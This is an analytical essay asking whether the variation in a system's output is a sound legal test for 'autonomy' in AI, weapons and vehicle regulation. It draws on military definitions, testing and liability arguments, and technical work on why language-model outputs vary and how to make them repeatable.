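# Is output nondeterminism a sound test of autonomy in AI regulation?

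## What a legal test of autonomy has to do

Engineers and lawmakers use "autonomy" to mean roughly a machine's capacity to act without a person directing each step, but they agree on little beyond that. Some engineers and military documents define a system as automated if it always gives the same output for the same input, and as autonomous if its output may vary. Other definitions depend on how far people are involved, whether the system learns in use, or whether it pursues goals. The choice of definition matters because governments now write rules for weapons, vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI) that apply to some machines and not to others.

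Suppose two systems sort loan applications, and each receives the same application twice. System A rejects it both times, while System B rejects it once and approves it once.

Under the output test, regulation would treat only system B as autonomous. But the example leaves out whether a loan officer reviews the decisions before they take effect. And if system A's rejection is a mistake, the system will repeat that mistake for as long as the lender uses it.

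### Scope and strictness

A definition in a statute can set a scope test, which is a condition that decides whether a rule applies to a system at all. A definition can also decide how strict the rule is for systems already in scope. The EU's Digital Services Act has a very simple scope test. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union counts as "very large" and has to assess the systemic risks of its service.

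*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes between which AI models a rule covers and how strictly it regulates them. The paper discusses training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10^26. Heim and Koessler think such a threshold works well as an initial filter, because training compute is easy to calculate and tracks capability closely enough to identify the models that warrant scrutiny. They do not want it to determine which safety measures a developer must finally take, because compute tracks capability imperfectly and capability tracks risk imperfectly. A crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator, while more demanding duties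 should depend on a measure that tracks risk more closely.

The same reasoning applies to autonomy. A crude test might be enough to decide who files a form, but deciding who may field a weapon would require a much better one.

### New York City's attempt

New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 shows the problem with a poor scope test. The law set up a task force to recommend how city agencies should explain, assess and disclose their automated decision systems, which it defined as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them. A spreadsheet fits that definition. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gave the example of an employee who enters figures, applies a summation formula and looks at the total. Read literally, the law put that employee's spreadsheet in the same class as a predictive model built with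 machine learning.

The task force began meeting in the summer of 2018 and spent most of that autumn and winter on the definition, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical review for the AI Now Institute, a research group. At a City Council hearing in April 2019, more than halfway through an eighteen-month term, the chairs admitted that the members still had no agreed definition and had not reviewed a single system that the city used. The members never agreed on a definition, and the task force largely stopped trying to decide which systems to cover and turned to how strictly to treat them. Its final report recommends that a new city office rank systems by priority, based on factors such as whether a system uses personal data, how easily staff can explain it, and how much it can affect someone's liberty or finances.

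How much of this was the definition's fault is open to dispute. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a non-government member who rejected the complaint, arguing that a broad definition was right, even if it included spreadsheets, and that a system's purpose should decide whether it counts. Richardson also faults the city, which declined to give members a list of the systems its agencies ran. Both points have merit, but the loose wording made it easier to avoid examining real systems. According to the task force's report, some members saw difficulties in reviewing real examples, partly because it was hard to identify which systems met the definition, and members eventually saw only four. Two months after the report came out, the NYCLU (2020), New York's civil liberties union, testified that the report gave residents little information on how the city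 used such systems.

### Four candidate properties

Automation is the easier word: a machine carries out a task without a person performing each step. For autonomy, four properties compete.

Output nondeterminism means that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Human involvement is how far a person must start, approve, supervise or be able to stop what the system does. On the view that autonomy depends on human involvement, a system is more autonomous the less involvement there is. Adaptivity means that the system's behaviour changes during use because of what it encounters. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of an objective explains the system's behaviour across changing circumstances.

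Lawmakers have mostly used the last three. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collects one hundred definitions of AI from laws, strategies and agreements in 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Autonomy or decision-making appears in 54% of them, usually in the sense of independence from human involvement, which is also the AI Act's sense. Learning appears in 46% and objectives in 33%. Nondeterminism is not among the elements into which Weitzel sorts the definitions. The closest match is a US defence statute that refers to systems acting "under varying and unpredictable circumstances", but this describes the system's surroundings, not the system itself. A legislature that adopted the output test would therefore depart from common practice. By Weitzel's count, however, a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a sundial, so departing from common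 practice is a weak objection to the test.

The properties often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. In one sentence of their standard AI textbook, quoted by Dahlke (2024) in *A.I. go by many names*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig expect computer agents to operate autonomously, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. But a system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat can keep a room at a set temperature for years without anyone touching it or the thermostat learning anything.

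The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020), a short guide from its law researchers, goes further and holds that no list of technical features can define an autonomous system. It describes autonomy as a relation between a machine and its operator that comes in degrees and varies by task, so an aircraft can be autonomous in holding its course but not at all in refuelling. If that is right, the output test is misdirected, because it covers only the machine and leaves out the operator. But the guide is describing how engineers use the word, and a regulator may have good reasons to use it differently, though those reasons would have to come from the purpose of the rule.

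### Internal state and chance

Some notation makes the output test precise. Let x be the input, y the output, and s the internal state, meaning everything stored inside the system that affects what it does. A deterministic system is one for which

y = f(x, s)

so that the same input and the same state always give the same output. A nondeterministic system has a further ingredient, a random draw r:

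y = f(x, s, r)

Here y can differ between two runs even when x and s are identical. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) reserves the word "stochastic" for nondeterminism that probability theory can describe, such as the roll of a fair die. Some variation in real computers is not guaranteed to fit such a description.

The problem for the output test is the system's state, s. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) uses a light button as its example of a deterministic system. Pressing the button when the light is off turns it on. Suppose the same button also turns the light off. Then the same input, a press, alternates between giving "on" and "off". This isn't mysterious, because we can see whether the light was already on.

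Suppose a machine stores a hidden number from 0 to 15. At each press it multiplies the number by 5, adds 3, takes the remainder after division by 16, then stores and displays the result. If the stored number starts at 7, five presses display 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. This looks like chance to someone who sees only x and y, but the machine has no r, and anyone who can read the stored number can work out every later display. *The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) describes a harder version, in which a program takes its starting number from the temperature of an internal component, so the user cannot recover the state even after seeing the result.

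The computer scientist Tony Hoare held that nondeterminism arises when one ignores or hides part of a process. *Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) goes further and concludes that there is no such thing, only incomplete information about how the process behaves. The legal problem arises even without that stronger claim. An inspector who resets the machine to 7 before every press will see 6 every time and call it automated, while one who keeps pressing without resetting it will see the output vary and call it autonomous. Any statute that used the output test would therefore have to say what happens to s between runs, and the usual wording, "same input, different output", does not.

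### Standards for judging a test

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition must include all cases that need regulation and exclude those that don't. It must be precise and understandable. People should be able to apply it with little effort and with the information they normally have, and it should remain usable as technology advances. Some of these requirements are legally binding. EU measures may not go beyond what their objectives require, and a US statute so vague that people have to guess at its meaning violates due process.

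Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list, and Schuett concludes that lawmakers should stop using the term to set scope. Instead, they should start from the risk they want to reduce and define scope by its main causes: how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. Both might run on the same model and vary their wording equally, but the second is riskier because it can spend money.

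Schuett accepts that none of the three kinds of cause is enough alone and suggests combining them, as in a rule for facial recognition in law enforcement that covers only systems trained on labelled examples. The proposal somewhat favours one candidate test of autonomy, the absence of human involvement, because Schuett's examples of risky capabilities include making decisions without it. But its underlying principle is neutral between the candidates. Under that principle, variable output belongs in a scope test if the variation causes harm or reliably accompanies something that does.

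Simple systems can also do harm. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of the algorithm British regulators used to set school grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. It used decades-old statistics, and the row over bias and transparency led senior civil servants to resign. O'Shaughnessy advises regulators to begin with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is unique to complex systems.

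Schuett's list omits one criterion, which is whether a developer can evade the definition. Heim and Koessler include it, and count it in favour of training compute because a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. A score on a particular benchmark is easier to adjust without changing much else. Weitzel points out a similar weakness in tests of human involvement, where a developer could have the system issue a "recommendation" with such confidence that the average user approves it without scrutiny.

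Put together, these sources suggest four questions to ask of any test of autonomy:

- Does it catch the systems that can do serious harm?
- Does it spare the ones that cannot?
- Can an inspector check it, with the access and time that inspectors really have?
- Does it resist evasion, so that escaping the rule means giving up the dangerous feature?

Schuett's requirement of flexibility falls under the first two, because a test that becomes outdated will miss risky systems or cover harmless ones.

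### Four systems to classify

Four examples will put the candidate tests under strain in different places.

| System | Input x | Internal state s | Random draw r | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | A press of the button | The number generator's stored value | None, if a program generates the symbols | Start each game |
| Air-defence gun | A radar track | Firing limits, ammunition left | None | Switch it to automatic; can switch it off |
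| Credit-scoring model | A loan application | Frozen weights | None in use | Approve each score |
| Travel-booking agent | A request, plus the fares and web pages it retrieves | Weights, the conversation so far | A draw for each piece of text | State the request |

The slot machine may contain just a longer version of the multiply-and-add machine above. A player can lose money on it, but it can only display symbols and pay out.

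The gun's computer compares the speed, range and heading of each incoming object with limits its designers set in advance, and fires when an object falls within all of them. It responds the same way to identical tracks as long as it has ammunition. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it fires without anyone approving each shot, which is how US policy defines an autonomous weapon.

The credit-scoring model has frozen weights (the numbers it learned in training no longer change), so the same application always gets the same score. A clerk then approves the score, with or without thinking about it. Chance played a part earlier, during training. Cooper and colleagues describe running training code for credit scores many times on different subsets of the data. Each run produces a slightly different model, so one applicant gets a spread of scores across them. The lender deploys one of those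 models, which gives the same application the same score every time, although a model from another run might have scored it differently.

The travel-booking agent is an AI agent, a model that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Its user asks for a trip to Lisbon by Thursday for under 300 euros, and the agent searches, compares, chooses and pays. It builds its text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same request can lead to different bookings. Fares also change, so a tester who sends the same request on Monday and Tuesday has not supplied the same x, and cannot tell whether two different bookings resulted from the random draw or the market.

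## The case for treating variable output as the mark of autonomy

One of the clearest statements of the output test is in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), a paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings for the London think tank Chatham House. Cummings describes an automated system as a computer that reasons by clear if-then-else rules. It is deterministic, so unless something breaks, "for each input the system output will always be the same". An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, guessing at the best course of action from its sensor data. Given the same input again, it "will not necessarily produce the exact same behaviour every time".

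Cummings attributes the difference to how much uncertainty a machine has to handle. A drone can find its way with a map of preferred routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, plus radar to show which altitudes are clear. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, work out where their paths might cross its own, and estimate what each will do in the next few seconds. This takes a huge amount of computation, so to act in time the car relies on best guesses drawn from probability distributions.

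Human pilots face the same divide. When a fire light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then follows a written procedure. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines after taking off from New York, and the captain had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or ditch in the Hudson River. Cummings uses that decision as an example of reasoning where the established rules do not fit. On this account, machines begin to need autonomy where the rules are incomplete.

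The most attractive part of the view is that variable output could be worth regulating even if it is not dangerous in itself, because it may be a sign that someone has given a machine work for which nobody could write complete rules. Under Schuett's principle, that would be enough to include variable output in a scope test, provided it reliably accompanies such work.

But the 2017 definition combines guessing with varying output, and a program can guess without varying its output. It might calculate that a shape is 80% likely to be a pedestrian, and brake whenever that figure exceeds 50%. The program is guessing, yet it makes the same guess every time it receives the same image. Cummings (2019) restated the distinction in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, keeping the guessing but leaving out the varying output. In this later version, automated systems follow "clear repeatable rules" based on unambiguous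 data, while autonomous systems generate alternatives and make decisions under uncertainty.

### Deterministic or merely predictable

Similar wording appears in military documents, though most of them do not state the output test itself. *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) is policy guidance from the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a joint programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. It says that automatic functioning requires "fixed inputs, rules, and defined outputs", and it calls automated behaviour "deterministic and largely predictable". It defines autonomous functioning as completing a task without human intervention, through behaviour that results from the interaction of a program with its surroundings. A reader could infer the output test from this contrast, but would have to add the claim that autonomous behaviour is nondeterministic,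 which the guidance does not make.

Andrew Williams supplied that half in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume that grew out of the campaign. He wrote that autonomous systems, unlike automatic ones, "will not always yield the same outputs under the same inputs and conditions". If "conditions" includes the machine's internal state, this is nondeterminism in the strict sense. However, Williams also attributes the variation to changes that the system detects in its environment, and a deterministic machine responds to those too, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in January and off in July because the temperature has changed.

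The chapter also describes a 2004 scheme that fits the output test badly. A study group of NATO's industrial advisers sorted unmanned systems into four levels: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. A system at the third level can run on fixed rules as long as its behaviour is directed at a goal. The group therefore accepted that a machine could be autonomous with fixed rules and no element of chance.

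British military doctrine used predictability to distinguish automated from autonomous systems. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2), an automated system follows a predefined set of rules, and knowing those rules "means that its output is predictable". An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among alternative courses of action. The overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, but "individual actions may not be". This wording goes back at least to a 2012 ministry document, which Williams quotes, and recurs almost unchanged in the ministry's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018).

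Neither British definition mentions nondeterminism. Whether someone can predict an output depends on what they know, and the definition of an automated system explicitly assumes an observer who knows the rules.

NATO's glossary is even further from the output test, since its entry on autonomy mentions neither nondeterminism nor unpredictability. NATO (2019) defined autonomy as a system's ability to function without outside intervention, within programmed limits and in line with desired goals, based on "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Of these texts, only Cummings's 2017 paper and Williams's chapter state outright that the same input may produce different outputs.

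### What one passed test proves

The best argument for using the output test in law starts with how engineers certify machines. In a basic test case, an engineer runs the machine on a chosen input and compares its output with the expected one. If the system is deterministic, the result holds for every later run from the same internal state and for every identical copy, so a manufacturer can sell thousands of units after testing only one.

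Let p be the probability that a system fails on a given input from a given state. If the system is deterministic, p is either 0 or 1, and a single run reveals which. If the system also makes a random draw, p can lie anywhere between. Suppose that a car's software fails to brake for a particular scene in 1% of runs, so p = 0.01. The software will pass a single test of that scene 99% of the time. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is

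(1 − p)^n

which for a hundred tests comes to about 37%. An examiner could watch a hundred flawless runs and approve the car, and a fleet that met the same scene 10,000 times would still fail to brake about 100 times.

Repeatability also matters after an accident. Investigators can restore a deterministic system to its earlier state, feed it the recorded input and watch the fault happen again. After the manufacturer repairs the software, the same replay shows whether the repair worked. If the car instead fails to brake at random with probability p = 0.01, a replay will nearly always show it braking correctly, both before and after the repair.

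In *Human-Machine Teaming*, the UK Ministry of Defence described assuring nondeterministic systems as "inherently difficult" and called for better test strategies, an understanding of common AI errors, and robust certification regimes. But the systems it was describing were also designed to adapt, so the statement does not show how much of the difficulty comes from variable output alone.

### From testing to liability

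When the same input can produce different outputs, a machine's maker also has trouble listing everything it might do. A controller that checks ten yes-or-no conditions and follows a fixed rule for each combination has 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to test. The maker can run them all and give the regulator a complete table of the controller's behaviour. If the controller picked its responses at random, the maker could at best list the possible responses and estimate how often each occurs.

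Advocates of the output test should not overstate this point, because complexity alone can make the list impossible. A deterministic program that reads a black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30, which is too many to test. Advocates can still defend the claim that variation adds to the difficulty, since even an input the maker has tested may produce a new output next time.

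The legal argument starts from negligence law, under which a manufacturer generally has to compensate people only for harm that a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen. If a machine's complete behaviour can be listed in a table, its manufacturer can hardly claim that a failure was unforeseeable. But the manufacturer of a variable system can point to the tests the system passed and argue that none of them gave warning of the failure. If courts accept that defence, the injured person bears the loss. An advocate would conclude that variable systems need their own rules, such as compulsory testing over many runs, or liability that does not depend on what the manufacturer could foresee.

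This argument is weakest on foreseeability. Negligence law does not normally require anyone to foresee the exact event, only the kind of harm. A manufacturer that knows its software will miss a pedestrian once in a hundred runs has foreseen the harm, even though it cannot say which run will go wrong. The advocate therefore has to show that manufacturers do not know the odds, and random variation alone does not prove this.

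Williams considers a version of this objection in a footnote. If designers know the probabilities of the possible outputs, a critic might call the system a very complicated automatic one. Williams replies that useful systems are unlikely to work that way, because a truly self-governing system must use algorithms that learn and adapt, which makes its individual actions unpredictable even if its overall behaviour is not. This reply somewhat weakens the output test, because it relies on learning instead of variation to distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones. The travel-booking agent is a difficult case for Williams, since it is useful and its output varies even if its weights never change in use.

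The UK government has traced the same legal difficulty to a different cause. In a 2023 white paper, which the CAA's *Speaking a Common Language* (2024) summarises for the civil aviation industry, it warned that autonomy can make it hard to assign responsibility for outcomes because some AI systems make decisions without the express intent or continuing control of a person. A system can make decisions this way whether or not its outputs vary.

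### A test that looks cheap

The output test also has a practical attraction that does not depend on these arguments. An inspector can send the same input twice and compare the answers without seeing the source code, judging whether a supervisor was paying attention, or having a theory of the machine's goals.

The test might also have helped Nevada avoid a drafting mistake. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the state's legislators wanted to permit driverless cars and defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decision-making. Modern cars constantly do this in crash-avoidance systems and even anti-lock brakes, so the law unintentionally placed heavy restrictions on vehicle sales, and the legislators soon repealed it. A law based on variable output would not cover anti-lock brakes that release a skidding wheel by fixed rules.

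The ministry observes that in everyday military talk, people call a system autonomous if it lasts a long time, reacts to its surroundings and needs little or no oversight, and that a landmine can sometimes fit this description. But a mine that explodes whenever something presses hard enough on it is deterministic, so the output test would exclude it. The test will often exclude simple weapons for the same reason it excludes car brakes.

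Proving that a system belongs under the rule can take only two runs, while showing that it does not may take thousands. If the two answers differ and the inspector has kept the internal state the same, the system is variable. Matching answers are much weaker evidence. A system that departs from its usual answer in 1% of runs will give matching answers about 98% of the time, and so will usually pass as automated. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the rule would therefore have good reason to ask for a short inspection.

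### An engineering description, so far

No binding law appears to use nondeterminism to define its scope. Weitzel's categories do not include it, which is good but not conclusive evidence, because the collection does not cover every statute on machines or liability for them.

The people who drew the distinction did not ask for such a law. Cummings introduced it to help readers understand how robots reason. The policy argument in the 2017 paper is that a ban on autonomous military technology may be impractical when companies sell similar technology commercially, and that armed forces should not field new systems without comprehensive testing. Kuptel and Williams advised policy makers to concentrate on the level of human control, accountability and the type of decision the machine takes over. Williams wrote in his own chapter that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant"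 to deciding how much human control is appropriate, although it matters for understanding what autonomy is.

The glossaries carry little legal weight. NATO (2021) states that its definitions "do not establish or modify NATO policy and doctrine". The British definitions came closer to having legal consequences, because the UK Ministry of Defence tied them to its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law. The ministry has since withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* in favour of a general publication on air power. Its *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023) tells military writers to look first in the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary*, then in NATO's terminology database, and only then among the ministry's own definitions.

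Some regulators have reached the advocate's conclusion on other grounds. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) gives separate guidance for certain systems, but selects them by technique and by what they control. The MAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) covers AI and machine learning in systems that directly influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A model with frozen weights falls within that scope even if it always gives the same answer to the same input. In a later notice, the MAA (2025) advised applicants for certified air systems to raise a special review item for its agreement, and pointed them to methods for assuring machine-learning software.

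The civil regulator, the CAA, gives the output test even less support. It grades autonomy by how much humans oversee and control a system, whether or not the system uses AI. In its view, a machine that performs a very simple task with no human oversight can be fully autonomous.

An engineer can use Cummings's distinction to decide how many times to run a test, and it matters little if a system is borderline. In a statute, the same distinction would determine who has to comply.

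### Sorting the four systems

The two halves of Cummings's 2017 definition, varying output and probabilistic reasoning, give different answers for two of the four example systems.

| System | Same input, different output? | Reasons by guessing? | Result under the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Yes, if only the button press counts as input; no, if the stored value is held fixed | No | Depends on how the law treats internal state |
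| Air-defence gun | No | No | Automated |
| Credit-scoring model | No | Yes, if the score estimates the chance of default | Automated |
| Travel-booking agent | Yes | Yes | Autonomous |

A loosely worded statute would classify a slot machine as autonomous. A drafter could exclude slot machines by specifying the internal state for each run, or by adding Cummings's requirement that the system make guesses about what to do. The second change would give up the simple comparison of outputs that made the test seem easy to apply.

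The credit-scoring model shows the reverse problem. It may well estimate how likely an applicant is to default, which is probabilistic reasoning in the ordinary sense. But it always gives the same output for the same input, so the output test groups it with the if-then systems, even though its maker could not write out its behaviour in a table.

For the travel-booking agent both halves agree, and the argument from certification applies with full force.

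The gun is automated on either half, and the UK has classified a real weapon of this kind the same way. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence maintained that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that systems such as Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, are "very highly automated". But under the US definition, such a gun is an autonomous weapon. A legislature that adopted the output test would classify the gun as the UK does, so its special rules would cover the software that books flights but not the gun.

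## Why AI outputs vary, and how the variation can be switched off

Of the four example systems, only the travel-booking agent is clearly autonomous under the output test. Its output varies for several unrelated reasons, and its developer can remove most of them without changing what the agent is able or allowed to do.

### Drawing the next word

The agent runs on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the sampler picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

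If z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of picking token i is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates j. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the leader.

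| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

At temperatures above zero, the sampler needs random numbers, which an ordinary program usually supplies. For example, if the earlier multiply-and-add machine starts at 7, its first five numbers, divided by 16, are 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625. Suppose the sampler takes the first token when the number is below 0.67, the second when it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third when it is higher. If the three scores stay the same for five steps, the sampler takes the first token three times, then the second, then the first again. Anyone who starts the machine at 7 will get that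 sequence. Starting it at 3 makes the second token appear at the second step instead of the fourth.

The starting number is called the seed. Fixing it turns the random draw r into part of the internal state s, so y = f(x, s, r) becomes y = f(x, s). Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) treat sampling this way in *Vosti*, as a deterministic function of the scores and the sampler's state. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoRun* on three large models at a temperature of 0.6. With a fixed seed, each of 32 prompts produced the same tokens when run alone as when run together with the others, although the outputs were at most eight tokens long.

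Zhao and colleagues had modified the software that runs the models. On an ordinary commercial service, fixing the seed may not be enough to stop the variation. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request to a hosted model 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies were all different programs, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct.

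### Rounding and other people's requests

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

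Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide each long sum among many small processing units. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects the popular explanation that output varies because these units finish in an unpredictable order. When the company repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

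The company traced the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in an order that suits the batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four numbers. When a request is alone, two processing units share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, one unit adds all four numbers and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

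Most rounding differences are too small to change which token has the highest score. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and all later text then builds on a different token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of each response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

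Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the parts of the software that added numbers in an order that depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

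Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference was only one of wording. The output test would still have counted it.

It is also unclear whether the original server was nondeterministic, since exactly the same set of requests from all its users would have produced the same answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the hardware and software setup, and the state of the batch, with no random term. A statute based on the output test would therefore have to specify whether other users' requests count as part of the input. If they do, an inspector can hardly ever supply the same input twice on a live service. Otherwise, a system can become autonomous under the test because the server is busy.

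### The price of repeatability

Hardware also affects the rounding. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch*, point out that greedy output can change with the number of GPUs that share a model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that it can also change with the type of GPU, and that calculating with more digits removes nearly all of the variation. A developer who wants identical answers therefore has to control the hardware as well as the batch.

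Switching off the variation slowed models down at first. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a 26-second job took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Other users' requests could slow down too. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server slowed from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

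Newer methods slow generation much less. Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed, rechecking it in blocks with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any block that fails, so only requests that must be repeatable need the extra work. Xin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, keep the fast software and fix only the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. On two open models, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard setup, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM.

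An inspector should not rely on the name "deterministic mode". Qin and colleagues tested four such configurations of vLLM and SGLang on two small models. Three of the four reproduced every score exactly on one model, but all four produced mismatches on the other in every kind of test, including changing the batch and reusing stored work from an earlier request. Matching every score is a stricter standard than the output test needs, since a tiny difference in a score may never change a word. Qin and colleagues also built their own system, which passed all 5,488 comparisons, so the difficulty is in the engineering.

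### When the world changes too

An agent's behavior can also vary because the information it acts on changes. A web page may load slowly or show a new fare, a deadline may pass, or a search tool may return results in a different order. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments. In three trials at temperature zero, it succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks. The paper lists network delays, changing replies from outside services and small fluctuations in the model as possible causes.

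In a larger study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing faults in real software. Even with the temperature set to zero, one agent solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the run. Small early differences grew into different strategies because an agent reads its own earlier steps before choosing the next one.

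Researchers can remove much of this variation as well. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email account, which always return the same result for the same call. *ContractBench* (2026) replaces the real clock with a virtual one and seeds every random element in the test. At temperature zero, the agents it tested behaved almost identically from run to run on 25 of its 33 tasks. Most of the remaining variation came from the other eight tasks, many of which had tight time limits.

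An inspector of the travel-booking agent would need something similar, such as a recorded copy of the airline websites, so that fare changes don't affect the comparison.

### Passing the test by a setting

Suppose a company runs two copies of the travel-booking agent with the same weights, access to airline websites and permission to charge a customer's card. Both run at T = 1, but copy A uses a fresh seed for every request. Copy B calculates its seed from the text of the request, and its server uses a fixed order of addition. Given the same request and the same recorded web pages, copy A may book different flights on different runs, while copy B always books the same flight. Under the output test, copy A is autonomous and copy B is automated.

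Suppose each request has a 1% chance of leading copy A to buy the wrong ticket. Copy B will also buy the wrong ticket for about 1% of requests, because its seeds vary as much as copy A's across many requests. But copy B will make the same mistake each time someone repeats one of those requests. Using copy B therefore takes the company outside the scope of the rule without reducing its customers' losses.

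Nondeterminism has a serious defect as a scope test, because a developer can switch it off to avoid regulation and still keep the full model, whereas staying under a compute threshold can mean training a weaker one. In vLLM, the main change is a single setting, which its *Batch Invariance* page shows switched on in a one-line command. A developer could even leave the software unchanged and attach a serial number to each request, so that no two inputs were ever the same.

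Other developers might find the test hard to pass for reasons unrelated to risk. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), image generators also give different results for the same seed when the batch changes, and nobody appears to have evaluated an equivalent fix for them. The law could therefore classify a program that draws birthday cards as autonomous, but not an agent that spends money.

### What the developer gives up

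Whether making a model's output repeatable harms its performance depends on how the developer does it. Setting the temperature to zero can make performance worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE, a model trained to repair software, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, and warns that lower values may cause worse performance or looping, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) explains that a higher temperature helps a model leave such a loop but does not correct the errors in learning that caused it.

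Setting the temperature to zero does not always reduce performance. Devstral-2, another coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, did equally well at 0.2 and at zero. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether a model could write out a mathematical expression so that it could be rebuilt correctly. Accuracy was higher at temperature zero (35.7%) than at 1 (13.9%).

A fixed seed avoids most of this problem, because the developer can keep whatever temperature works best. However, it removes the chance of a different answer on a second attempt. In one setup, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on the first try and 52.9% within five tries. The developer can get this benefit back by listing five seeds in advance and trying each in turn. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* guide recommends separate seeds to get varied answers that are still reproducible. With five seeds, the agent as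 a whole would try five possibilities and remain deterministic.

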